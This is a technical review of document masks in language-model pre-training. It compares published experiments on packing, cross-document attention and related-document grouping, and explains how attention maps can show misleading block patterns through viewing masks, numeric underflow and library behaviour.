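In models without a causal mask, each token can attend to later documents as well as earlier ones, so even the first document in a sequence is exposed to unrelated text. If attention were spread evenly across a sequence of eight equally long documents, 87.5% of it would go to unrelated documents, compared with about 75% under a causal mask.

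*LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters, which learn to restore hidden tokens, often many at once, using the text on both sides. The developers found that a document mask consistently improved continued pre-training, and they considered it more fundamental than the other techniques they tried at that stage.

*UltraLLaDA* (2025) compares a document mask with a simpler remedy, an end-of-document token at each boundary. The researchers extended a diffusion model to long contexts with packed sequences of 64,000 tokens, mostly taken from books. They trained one version with the mask, one with full attention and the boundary token, and one with full attention and no boundary token. Both the mask and the token helped. This fits the evidence that models can learn to use a separator, and it means that comparing a mask with unmarked boundaries can overstate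 the mask's benefit.

The mask is also used in encoders, which produce representations of a text rather than continuing it. *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) describes an encoder that blocks attention across document boundaries, which its developers call "contamination-free packing".

### What published models use

Most reports on large models state whether a document mask was used but don't test the choice. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was pre-trained without one on 14.8 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, after context extension and fine-tuning, the model did well at finding a planted sentence in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. A document mask in pre-training is therefore not necessary for that skill, although the test is fairly easy.

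*DeepSeek-V4* mentions the switch to a document mask in one sentence and gives no reason for it. The new models were trained on sequences that grew from about 4,000 tokens to 1 million, and a mask is more likely to matter in longer sequences. They outperform their predecessors on most benchmarks, but DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the training data and the optimiser, so the improvement doesn't show whether the mask helped.

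The Olmo 3 family of open models used ordinary concatenate-then-split packing in the main training stages and a document mask only during long-context extension (*Olmo 3*, 2025). This matches Meta's finding about where the mask matters. The extension stage used 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one.

By contrast, Reflection used the mask at every length when training Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes pre-training on sequences of about 16,000 tokens, followed by stages at 32,000 and 512,000. In those stages, the packing program also kept documents whole.

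Some smaller research models are still trained without a document mask, including the 1.7 and 3 billion parameter models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. The paper does block attention within some documents, to prevent text from attending to short reflections inserted before it.

| Model | Main pre-training | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | No mask, 2K | – |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Mask, 8K | Mask, up to 128K |
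| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | No mask, 4K | Mask in fine-tuning |
| KORMo (2025) | Mask | – |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | No mask, 8K | Mask in long-context extension |
| LLaDA2.0 (2025) | – | Mask in continued pre-training |
| Synthetic Persona models (2026) | No mask, 2K | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Mask, from 4K to 1M | – |
| Beam (2026) | Mask, 16K | Mask, 32K and 512K |

A dash means the table gives no information about that stage. The newest large models in the table use the mask throughout pre-training. With fast attention kernels, the mask adds little overhead, so developers may adopt it even if they expect only a small benefit.

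### Which comparisons isolate the mask

A comparison isolates the mask's effect if the two models differ in nothing else. The hospital-record study comes closest, because it also repeats the training with several seeds. *KORMo*, Zhu and colleagues and the 64,000-token test with Llama 3 also compare models with and without a mask under otherwise matched settings. Zhao and colleagues do the same when they compare the mask with random or single-source packing, but their comparison with retrieval packing also changes which documents are packed together.

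Even a well-matched comparison measures only the total effect of the mask. It cannot separate the effects of removing unrelated text, shortening the context and changing attention sinks.

### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is between Zhao and colleagues, who found a substantial benefit with an 8K window, and Meta, which found little effect in Llama 3. Both used the same window length, so it cannot explain the difference.

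How much a mask helps may depend on the amount of training and the size of the model. Llama 3 trained on about 100 times as many tokens as Zhao and colleagues' models, and its largest version has about 300 times as many parameters. A larger model with more training may learn to ignore earlier documents without a mask.

A smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. In models with 0.3 billion parameters trained on 13 billion tokens, the mask lowered perplexity from 15.47 to 12.44, or about 0.22 nats. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same 2K window, the difference was about 0.09 nats. The two experiments differed in test data, model size and training length, so they are only weak evidence of a trend. Zhao and colleagues warn that larger models might give different results.

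The gain also depends on the training data. Gains on individual sources ranged from 4% to 33%, so two developers with different mixtures of code, web pages and books could measure quite different averages. The number of documents in each sequence depends on both the mixture and the window length.

The test format also favours the masked model. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity on one document at a time, which is how a document-masked model processes all its training text. A model trained with random packing usually processes a document after several others, so a document on its own is less like its training inputs. This does not make the test unfair, because many real prompts also contain a single text.

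Finally, the two findings may differ less than they seem to. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an 11% reduction in perplexity corresponded to only a 1.3 percentage point gain in next-token accuracy. In *KORMo*, the mask added 1.1 points to the average benchmark score. Meta might have described effects of that size as limited, but we can't tell without its figures.

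## When does attention across documents help?

Attention across documents can help when the documents in a packed sequence are related, because the model can learn to use earlier documents to predict later ones. A document mask would prevent this. The gains are clearest on tasks that require the model to use or combine several texts. For ordinary web text in random order, the evidence favours a mask.

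### Why sharing a sequence matters

If two texts are in the same sequence, tokens in the later text can attend to the earlier one. If they are in different sequences, the first text can affect how the model processes the second only by changing the model's parameters during training. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning* that this indirect connection is weaker, and prove it for a simplified transformer.

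The proof measures how strongly a function *y* can depend on two texts *A* and *B* together. Its separation rank is the smallest *R* for which

$$y(A,B) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(A)\, g'_r(B)$$

A function of rank 1 is a single product, so it cannot check whether the two texts agree. For example, a function that returns 1 if both texts name the same city from a list of 50, and 0 otherwise, has rank 50.

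For a transformer with *L* layers and vectors of *d* entries, the logarithm of the rank can grow in proportion to *Ld* when both texts share a sequence. If the model instead trains on *A* in one step and processes *B* in the next, the logarithm can grow at most in proportion to

$$\left(L - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_3 \tfrac{1}{\eta}\right) d$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Both results leave out logarithmic factors, and the second also ignores contributions too small to matter. With learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the difference is equivalent to losing about four to six layers.

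The loss comes from the small learning rate, η. Each layer of the simplified model multiplies a query, a key and a value, so the output after *L* layers is a sum of products with up to 3^*L* factors. When *A* appeared in an earlier training step, every factor that comes from *A* is multiplied by η. With η = 10⁻⁴, three such factors shrink a product by a factor of 10¹², so products with many factors from *A* have almost no effect.

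The simplified model leaves out the softmax, and the proof covers a single update, whereas real training may repeat a fact many times. The proof is also about what a network can represent, which may differ from what the network learns.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by training a RoBERTa model further on sentences from similarity tasks together with related sentences from Wikipedia. The average score was 61.0 when related sentences were in the same training example and 58.8 when they were in separate examples of the same batch. Putting random Wikipedia sentences in the same example gave 60.0, so less than half of the 2.2-point difference came from relatedness.

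In a more controlled test, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models recalled each one but did no better than chance on the combined question unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could combine the facts without writing out that step when both appeared in the same training document.

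However, the models could often combine facts from separate documents when one fact was invented and the other was something they already knew from pre-training, such as who created the programming language Python.

Randomly packed documents are rarely related in a useful way. In a collection of 235 million documents, the chance that the next document is one of the current document's ten closest neighbours is about one in 23 million. Masking attention between randomly packed documents therefore loses very little, and attention across documents helps only if developers change which documents share a sequence.

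### Putting related documents together

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) did this in *In-context Pretraining* with 235 million web pages, or 306 billion tokens. They used a retrieval model to turn the first 512 tokens of each page into a vector, and a search program to find the ten pages with the most similar vectors. They then linked similar pages to form a graph.

The next step was to find a path that visits every page once and moves between similar pages as often as possible. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is too hard to solve exactly at this scale, so the program started from a page with few links and moved repeatedly to the most similar unvisited neighbour. When the current page had no unvisited neighbours, the program jumped to another page with few links. Finally, it cut the path into sequences of 8,192 tokens.

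Shi and colleagues trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on sequences in this order. They compared them with models trained on random sequences and on sequences that place each page with its closest neighbours, even if this repeats some pages often. These are results for the three methods:

| Test | Random order | Neighbours with repeats | In-context pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification with 32 examples | 70.1 | 65.5 | 74.9 |
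| Reading comprehension, six datasets | 37.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| HotpotQA, one of the six | 10.5 | 14.4 | 21.9 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved documents | 28.5 | 20.1 | 32.2 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 17.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved documents | 48.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 40.2 | 48.0 |

(The classification figures are averages of the seven scores in the paper, which prints lower averages of 66.0, 61.8 and 71.3.)

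In-context pretraining helped most when the prompt contained useful text. The score on HotpotQA more than doubled. The model did no better on questions it had to answer from memory, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it memorises less. This may be because training does less to store a fact in the model's parameters when the model can find that fact in the previous document.

A separate test varied how closely related the documents were. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.2 with random order, 7.9 with documents from the same broad topic cluster and 7.3 with close neighbours. But when near-duplicates were left in, perplexity rose to 8.3, probably because the model could predict a page by copying the one before it.

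Shi and colleagues found that packing related documents together works better than packing random ones when tokens can attend across documents. They did not train a model with a document mask, so their results don't show whether packing related documents is better than masking. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison and found that retrieval packing and the document mask performed similarly.

### Packing documents for the same question

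*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on questions answered from memory. The questions come from the datasets HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and each requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. For every question, the datasets list the relevant articles and distractors, which are articles on similar topics that do not contain the answer.

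In the first of the experiment's two stages, the researchers continued training three models on the articles: Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion. Each training sequence held one or more articles, with a separator token between articles and attention across them. The researchers regrouped the articles on every pass through the data and trained until the loss stopped improving.

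The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions without access to the articles. A model first had to write out the titles and text of the articles it needed, then give its answer. The hallucination rate is the share of correctly named articles whose text the model got wrong. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2-3B, in percent:

| Articles per sequence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA hallucination | 2Wiki accuracy | 2Wiki hallucination |
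|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.73 | 31.24 | 62.32 | 21.83 |
| 2 | 64.85 | 14.24 | 76.35 | 5.24 |
| 4 | 66.85 | 21.43 | 78.53 | 4.55 |
| 6 | 67.52 | 24.85 | 79.23 | 4.62 |
| 8 | 66.18 | 28.38 | 77.47 | 7.69 |
| 10 | 62.63 | 44.49 | 77.33 | 8.46 |

Accuracy was highest with six articles, while hallucination on HotpotQA was lowest with two and rose sharply at ten. In Gemma, ten articles raised the HotpotQA hallucination rate from 15.52% to 47.40% and reduced accuracy from 58.64% to 57.73%. Prato and colleagues suggest that the model's memories of articles become entangled when too many appear together. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was tested only with one and two articles, and its accuracy on HotpotQA improved from 64.29% to 72.3%.

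Higher accuracy does not always come with less hallucination, because the hallucination measure is strict. In one example, Gemma correctly answered that the television series *Gotham* was based on characters from DC Comics, but its response counted as a hallucination because it called an episode the 67th instead of the 68th.

The articles in each sequence came from the same question's list, so the distractors were on similar topics too, and some sequences contained exactly the articles that the model later had to recall together. If a list has ten articles, two of them relevant, random pairing puts those two together in one pass out of nine on average, while a sequence of all ten always contains both. Ordinary pre-training data has no such lists. Prato and colleagues also did not test groups of unrelated articles, so their results don't show that random packing would bring the same gains.

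### What produced the gain

To test the role of attention, Prato and colleagues trained Gemma on pairs of HotpotQA articles with attention across documents turned off. They did this for only one model, one dataset and one group size. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Sequences per batch | One article | Two articles, attention allowed | Two articles, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58.64 | 63.74 | 61.18 |
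| 64 | 60.07 | 65.74 | 60.29 |

Prato and colleagues conclude that packing no longer helps when attention across documents is blocked. This is clear with 64 sequences, where the gain falls from 5.67 points to 0.22, but with 32 sequences half of the gain remains. Part of this may come from having twice as many articles in each batch, since single articles also scored higher in the larger batch. Prato and colleagues report no measure of random variation in the scores, so the size of the attention effect is uncertain.

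Changing the groups on every pass was just as important. When the same two articles stayed together in the same order throughout training, accuracy fell from 63.74% to 56.95%, below the result for single articles. Hallucination rose from 11.09% to 32.91%. Keeping the pairs but shuffling their order gave 61.18% accuracy and 14.88% hallucination.

One likely reason is that a model trained with article B always following article A learns to predict B partly from A's text. That cue is missing when the model later has to recall B alone. Shuffling the order gives the model some practice at predicting each article without the other before it.

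Attention across documents also made training longer. With 32 sequences per batch, Gemma's loss levelled off after 1.6 million articles, counting repeats, when each sequence held one article. This rose to 1.9 million with two articles per sequence, 2.8 million with four and 5.5 million with eight. With attention between articles blocked, the figure for pairs was 1.7 million, close to that for single articles. The best settings therefore take considerably more computing time, even before counting the extra attention within each sequence.

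### Mixing languages in one sequence

Trillion Labs, a Korean company, allowed attention across documents to help its model transfer what it learned from English to languages with much less training text. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes the model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, of which about 85% were English and 10% Korean.

Its method, cross-lingual document attention, packs documents in at least two languages, such as English and Korean, into each sequence and uses a mask that lets tokens attend across the boundary between languages. If a sequence contains one English and one Korean document, this mask is the same as an ordinary causal mask, so the main change is in the packing.

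The description does not require the documents to share a topic, so an English page about football could precede a Korean page about cooking. The model might still learn something general about switching between languages, but the earlier page would contain few facts that help predict the later one.

Trillion-7B performed well for its amount of training. When it answered a question correctly in English, it also answered the Korean version correctly 77.5% of the time. Among models trained on far more text, Qwen 2.5 reached 77.4%, and a Llama 3.1 model trained on 15 trillion tokens reached 67.7%.

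None of these comparisons isolates the mask, because the models also differ in data, vocabulary and architecture. Trillion Labs ran controlled experiments on data filtering, the final stage of training, the variety of Korean text and the size of the Korean vocabulary, but none removed the cross-lingual packing or blocked attention between documents. The evidence in *Trillion 7B Technical Report* is therefore not enough to support its claim that consistent performance across languages confirms the method's effectiveness. The *KORMo* team did not try the method and leaves it for future work.

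### Testing the mask on unrelated and related text

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested the mask on several kinds of text. They studied pre-training when text is scarce but computing power is not. Their main models had 300 million parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens, and trained for many passes on the same 200 million tokens of web text (about 164,000 documents).

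To get more from this text, Kim and colleagues had a larger model rewrite each document several times in the style of a Wikipedia article. They either shuffled the rewritten versions among all the other documents or joined all versions of one document into a long "megadocument". The effect of a document mask (Appendix C) depended on the text:

| Training text | Better setting |
|---|---|
| Real web text only | Document mask |
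| Real text and shuffled rewritten versions | No clear difference |
| Naturally related documents, with repeated passes | No document mask |

The related documents included news articles about the same events and web pages in the order a crawler collected them. Removing the mask for these documents gave a large benefit, but only when the model trained on them repeatedly. Kim and colleagues do not explain why repetition was necessary.

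Training on the megadocuments used no document mask, so that each version could attend to the ones before it. With eight rewritten versions of each document, joining them gave a lower loss on ordinary web text than shuffling them. Both setups allowed attention across documents, so the comparison directly tests the effect of grouping. The loss was lowest when the real document came after its rewritten versions, possibly because the model learns more from reconstructing a detailed text from simpler ones than from doing the reverse.

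Kim and colleagues estimate that, with 32 versions, training on megadocuments worked as well as training on 1.64 times as much real text, compared with 1.48 times for shuffled versions. Some of this advantage came from longer training, because the model could make more passes over the megadocuments before overfitting. With the training settings that were best for shuffled versions, megadocuments still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions.

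Kim and colleagues initially had difficulty reproducing the benefits of in-context pretraining. They suspected that a random sample of 200 million tokens contained too few closely related pages, so they sorted a much larger collection, for example 20 billion tokens, by similarity and took 200 million tokens from that ordering. In-context pretraining then gave a large improvement on similar text, and the improvement grew as the proportion of related documents in the sample rose. Developers with a small or very varied collection may therefore gain little from sorting it.

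### The same words for opposite settings

Papers on this subject use similar phrases for opposite settings. "Masking" refers to blocking attention, so enabling cross-document masking means disabling cross-document attention. Kim and colleagues use both terms, and in one sentence they write "disabling cross-document attention" where the context shows that they mean disabling the mask:

| Wording | Document mask | Attention across documents |
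|---|---|---|
| Enabling cross-document masking (Kim and colleagues) | On | Blocked |
| Enabling cross-document attention (Kim and colleagues, Prato and colleagues) | Off | Allowed |
| Disabling cross-document attention (Prato and colleagues) | On | Blocked |
| Disabling cross-document attention (Kim and colleagues, in one sentence) | Off | Allowed |

*Trillion 7B Technical Report* adds to the confusion in a diagram caption by calling a mask that blocks attention between documents the "standard causal mask". An ordinary causal mask allows such attention. The safest way to tell which kind of mask is meant is to check whether a token in the second document can attend to the first.

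### How far relatedness explains the results

Differences in how closely the packed documents are related explain most of the apparent conflict between these findings and the case for masking. Kim and colleagues found that the better setting depended on the kind of text, and Shi and colleagues found that perplexity fell as the documents became more closely related. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since retrieval packing closed most of the gap between random packing and the document mask.

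Retrieval packing might have done even better with more closely related documents. Zhao and colleagues chose each next document from a buffer of 3,072 documents, while Shi and colleagues searched batches of about 50 million. A larger pool should contain closer matches, but no experiment has compared the best available grouping with a document mask at that scale.

The benefit also depends on how people will use the model. In-context pretraining helped models use text in the prompt but did not improve their answers from memory. Prato and colleagues did improve answers from memory by training on groups of linked articles, but the questions required recalling several articles from those same groups. For hospital records, *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* points out that the model makes each prediction from a single patient's history. Training with attention across patients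 would therefore give it practice at something it never has to do.

Prato and colleagues found that keeping the same related articles together on every pass made recall worse. Kim and colleagues also kept their training windows fixed across passes, but attention between related documents lowered their loss. Both studies grouped related documents, so relatedness does not explain the different results. Prato and colleagues measured recall of particular training articles, while Kim and colleagues measured prediction of new text. Fixed groups might harm recall and help prediction, but neither study tested both.

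Developers do not have to make the same choice for every document. They can give related texts, such as the files of one software project, a shared group number and apply the mask between groups:

$$j \le i \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma(i) = \gamma(j)$$

Here γ(*i*) is the group number of token *i*. Tokens can then attend to earlier texts in their own group but not to unrelated ones. Beam's packing program could accommodate something similar. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the program masks attention between the documents it packs, but leaves unchanged any source that already comes in coherent pieces as long as a training sequence. Kim and colleagues allowed attention both within and between megadocuments. They could have tested a group mask by blocking only the attention between megadocuments.

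## What does a block pattern in an attention map show?

A block pattern in an attention map is direct evidence only of the viewing mask, the mask a program applied when it computed the map. The training mask affects the map indirectly, through what the model learned. If the viewing mask separates the documents, blocks appear regardless of what the model learned. Otherwise, the blocks come from the model's parameters or a software fault. These cases are easy to confuse because tiny attention weights look like zeros in a picture, and common software can add or drop a document mask without warning.

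### What determines the map

A program computes an attention map from a trained model, an input text and a viewing mask. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the scores $s_{ij}$ and on which tokens the viewing mask permits. The training mask can affect these weights only through the model's parameters, which help determine the scores.

From the second layer onwards, the viewing mask also affects the scores, so a document mask can change the map within blocks as well as between them. The input can change the map too. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, removing the start token made Gemma 7B's attention maps much smoother with the same parameters.

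Some published pictures of blocks show masks, not attention maps. *Efficient LLM Pretraining* (2024), an online tutorial, prints a causal mask and a document mask for three short sentences packed together. Both show which token pairs the masking rule allows, so they would be identical for every model.

### Four combinations of training and viewing

A developer can train a model with or without a document mask, and anyone can later view its attention with or without one. A causal mask applies in all four cases:

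| Document mask in training | Document mask in viewing | Are there blocks? | What the map can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Only if the model produces them | How the model treats earlier documents under its training conditions |
| No | Yes | Always | Attention within documents, under unfamiliar conditions |
| Yes | Yes | Always | Attention within documents, under its training conditions |
| Yes | No | Only if the model produces them | How the model reacts to earlier documents it could never attend to in training |

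If no document mask was used in training or in the forward pass that produced the map, any low attention between documents comes from the model's parameters. The map alone does not show that the model detected the boundary, because heads that attend mostly to recent tokens also produce low attention there.

If a document mask is applied only when viewing the attention map, it guarantees the blocks, so they don't show how the model treats earlier documents. The pattern inside the blocks may also be unusual, because the model wasn't trained with the mask. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) tested a similar mask, which divides a prompt into blocks that cannot attend to each other. The exception is the last block, which contains the user's question and can attend to all the others. Applying this mask to a model trained with full attention reduced average accuracy from 67.9% to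 48.0%. To fix this, the paper proposes fine-tuning the model with the same mask.

*Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) also describes what happens to the attention weights when a model processes parts of its context separately. Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0.69 nats if a token divides its attention equally between two tokens, and 1.61 if it divides it equally among five. In models trained with full attention, tokens that attended to separately processed text had unusually high entropy, and higher entropy went with worse performance. A diffuse pattern in such a map may therefore come from the mask used to make it. Neither paper tested an ordinary document mask, which would also stop the last block from attending to the others.

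If a document mask was used both in training and when making the map, the map shows how the model distributes attention within each document under the masking it was trained with. The map does not confirm that the model was trained this way, because applying the mask to a model trained without it would produce the same empty areas. Some document masks also don't give perfect blocks. In one recipe in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, every document could attend to a fixed start token at the beginning of the sequence. A map made with that mask would have blocks plus a column that can be non-zero in every row.

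**A document mask only in training.** The model now receives several documents that can attend to each other, which never happened in training. It is tempting to assume that the mask taught the model to avoid earlier documents, but the mask removed any pressure to learn this. If $g_{ij}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight $a_{ij}$, the rate at which it changes with the score is

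$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_m a_{im}\, g_{im}\Big)$$

For a forbidden token, $a_{ij}$ is zero, so the whole expression is zero. Training therefore never directly adjusted the score between two tokens in different documents. Once the mask is removed, those scores are whatever the query and key produce with parameters learned from pairs of tokens within the same document.

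The model might treat the earlier document as the beginning of the current text and attend to it heavily. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, however, the masked model had the lowest distraction proportion, perhaps because it had become better at selecting relevant text. Weak attention to an earlier document therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on unmasked sequences and learned to respond to separators.

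### A learned block that looks like a mask

Suppose a token can attend to three tokens in an earlier document and two in its own document, including itself. The model has learned to give the earlier tokens scores of −6 and its own document's tokens scores of 0. The exponential of −6 is about 0.00248, so the earlier document receives

$$\frac{3e^{-6}}{3e^{-6} + 2e^{0}} = \frac{0.00744}{2.00744} = 0.37\%$$

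of the attention in total. These are the weights with and without a document mask:

| | Each earlier token | Earlier document in total | Each token in its own document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores, causal mask only | 0.12% | 0.37% | 49.8% |
| Document mask | 0 | 0 | 50% |

On a linear colour scale with 256 levels from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.12% gets the same colour as zero, and the weights of 49.8% and 50% differ by at most one level. The two maps therefore look alike, although a mask imposed one pattern and the model learned the other. A logarithmic scale separates them, because 0.12% is about 10⁻²·⁹ and zero has no logarithm.

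Cells that look empty can also add up to a large share of the attention. If the earlier document has 3,000 tokens instead of three, all with scores of −6, each receives only 0.026% of the attention, but together they receive 79%. The map would show two bright cells and a dark area. Adding up the earlier document's weights in each row, as the distraction proportion does, avoids mistaking the dark area for a lack of attention.

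### When an exact zero is misleading

In exact arithmetic, only a score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero. Computers round, so there are other ways to get one.

Some software uses a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. The widely used Transformers library (Hugging Face, 2025) does this in its "eager" attention code, the ordinary version that computes the full table of weights. The code adds the lowest number that the format can represent, which is about −3.4 × 10³⁸ in Float32. The exponential of such a number is too small to represent, so the weight becomes exactly zero (underflow). For practical purposes, the result is the same as with minus infinity.

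A learned score can underflow too, if the format cannot represent very small weights. The table shows how far a token's score must be below the highest score in its row before its weight rounds to zero, assuming that the highest-scoring token receives nearly all the attention:

| Format of the saved weights | Smallest positive number | Score gap that gives zero |
|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | About 17 |
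| BFloat16 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | About 93 |
| Float32 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | About 104 |

(The last two gaps are about 87 on hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero.)

The main risk is saving the map in Float16, which can round small positive weights to zero. If the earlier tokens in the example have scores of −16, their weights are about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, and Float16 rounds them to its smallest positive number. With scores of −17, the weights are about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, and Float16 rounds them to zero. Each token in the current document then has a weight of exactly 50%, so the saved map is identical to one made with a document mask. Float32 would keep these weights positive.

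The opposite problem occurs in rows where the mask forbids every token, which can happen with padding at the start of a sequence. If the mask uses minus infinity, the softmax fails on such a row. With the lowest Float32 number, all the scores become practically equal, because an ordinary score is too small to change a number of that size, and the softmax spreads the attention evenly. In a table with eight columns, every cell in the row would be 12.5%, including cells that the causal mask forbids. Such a row looks like very diffuse attention across all the documents but contains no information about the model.

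With PyTorch versions before 2.5, Hugging Face's default attention code instead removes the mask from these rows, so those tokens can attend to everything.

### Getting the weights out

FlashAttention has no full table of attention weights to return. PyTorch's built-in attention function, SDPA, which Transformers uses by default, does not return the weights either, so a program usually has to switch to the eager attention code to draw a map. The map then comes from a different computation than the one the model normally uses, and the two may apply different masks.

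According to an older note in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, the library printed a warning and automatically switched to the eager code if a user asked for attention weights. Other versions have returned empty results or stopped with an error, and users solved this by selecting the eager code themselves.

The automatic switch could lose even the causal mask. In the forum thread *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a user printed the weights of one first-layer head for a six-token input. The first token gave 35% of its attention to itself and 65% to the five later tokens, although a token in a causal model cannot attend to later ones. According to a reply, this happened because the library used SDPA by default and did not return the causal mask. A copy of Llama 2 not hosted by Hugging Face produced the expected lower triangular weights.

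In the first layer, dividing each permitted weight by the sum of the permitted weights recovers the correct values, because a missing mask has not yet changed the queries and keys. The second token's printed weights on the first two tokens were 0.3714 and 0.3745, so the correct values are 0.498 and 0.502. This does not work in later layers if the missing mask also affected the first layer's outputs.

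The current eager code always builds the causal mask, but users who write their own attention function to record the weights can still lose it. Hugging Face warns in *Attention backends*, part of its Transformers 5.12 documentation, that a custom function also needs a registered mask function. Without one, the library passes no mask, and the causal and document limits can silently disappear.

A mask with the wrong numbers can create faint blocks. Many programs mark permitted tokens with 1 and forbidden tokens with 0. Hugging Face warns against adding such a mask to the attention scores, because adding 0 leaves a forbidden token available and adding 1 only slightly favours a permitted one. Suppose the last token of a sequence has equal scores for three tokens from an earlier document and two from its own. Without the mask, each would get 20% of the attention. Adding the mask gives each earlier-document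 token 11.9% and each token in its own document 32.2%, so the map shows a preference for the current document that the model never learned. In other rows, the mistake would be visible as attention to later tokens.

### Boundaries inferred from position numbers

A user can get a document mask without asking for one. *Enhancing Training Efficiency Using Packing with Flash Attention* (2024) proposed using position numbers to mark where each packed example begins.

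The Transformers library now does something similar in its eager code. It adds a document mask wherever the position number does not rise by exactly one, if the user supplies no attention mask and the program is not using a cache of earlier keys and values.

The FlashAttention code in Hugging Face (2025) infers boundaries differently. It does so only when the batch contains a single packed sequence, and it starts a new document wherever the position number is zero. It discards an attention mask that consists entirely of ones, since such a mask marks no padding, whereas the eager code does not look for boundaries when given the same mask.

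The two sets of rules can disagree about the same input. The table assumes that positions restart at zero for each document, that there is no cache, and that the user supplies no separate list of boundaries:

| Input | FlashAttention | Eager code |
|---|---|---|
| One packed sequence, no attention mask | Documents separated | Documents separated |
| One packed sequence, attention mask of ones | Documents separated | Not separated |
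| Several packed sequences, no attention mask | Not separated | Documents separated |
| Several packed sequences, attention mask of ones | Not separated | Not separated |

Both disagreements can lead to a wrong conclusion. With one packed sequence and a mask of ones, which the library's tokenizers normally supply, FlashAttention keeps the documents apart. If someone then switches to the eager code to get a map, the map shows cross-document attention that did not occur in the original run. With several packed sequences and no attention mask, FlashAttention lets tokens attend across documents, but the eager map has perfect blocks. Someone could wrongly conclude from those blocks that training kept the documents apart.

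Missing position numbers cause a related fault. Bakshi (2025), in *Understanding Sequence Packing*, traced which functions the Transformers library called during a run. When the packed sequence had no position numbers, the library called the wrong FlashAttention function and produced incorrect outputs and loss values. A developer may therefore believe that a model was trained with a document mask when it was not.

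A mask made of document numbers can stop separating documents when a model moves between libraries. NVIDIA replaces a function in Transformers so that the library can read such masks. Without that replacement, the eager code converts every number above zero to "true", so the mask blocks only padding and the map shows attention across documents.

The inferred boundaries may also be in the wrong places. Forgather, a training library, can restart positions after each end-of-text token. Its *Explicit Document Boundary Tracking* explains that some models use the same token for padding, so every padding token counts as a new document. In a map, this would produce a row of single-cell blocks along the diagonal. If the program instead relies on a token that ends each chat message, it splits one conversation into many blocks. Storing each document's starting position avoids both problems.

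Blocks of equal length that ignore document boundaries suggest a fixed-length mask like SkyLadder's. Transformers supports such masks under the name chunked attention.

A correct block pattern does not rule out information passing between documents, because an attention map does not show the recurrent layers in models such as Qwen3.5. According to Hugging Face's *Padding-free training*, these layers ignore boundaries inferred from position numbers, and no error or warning appears. Hugging Face recommends preparing the boundaries in advance and passing them to the model explicitly.

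The most reliable way to draw a map in Transformers is with a complete mask that has one row per query and one column per key. The eager code uses this mask exactly as given, so the mask must include the causal rule as well as any document boundaries. FlashAttention does not accept such masks. Reporting the mask, position numbers, attention code and number format alongside the map lets readers check what could have produced the blocks.

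## Which tests separate an imposed pattern from a learned one?

The clearest test is to replace the earlier document with different text of the same length and compare the model's outputs on the later document. If a document mask separates the two documents and no other kind of layer connects them, the outputs stay the same up to rounding. If the model has only learned to attend less to the earlier document, the outputs change at least slightly. Two easier checks come first, and later tests can show which cue a learned boundary depends on.

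In order of cost, these are the basic tests:

| Test | A viewing mask made the blocks | The model learned the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the scores before masking | Scores for the earlier document can be ordinary | Scores for the earlier document are low |
| Compare heads and layers | The same edges everywhere | Edges differ between heads |
| Replace the earlier document | Later outputs match | Later outputs change |
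| Remove the viewing mask | Blocks usually fade | There is no document mask to remove |

### Inspecting the configuration and the scores

The settings of the training program show which training mask it used. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes a packing program that gives tokens segment IDs to mark the document boundaries and restarts the positions at each boundary. An end-of-text token alone is not a sign of a mask, since GPT-3's training data had one but its training used no document mask. The program that draws the attention map has its own settings, which determine the viewing mask.

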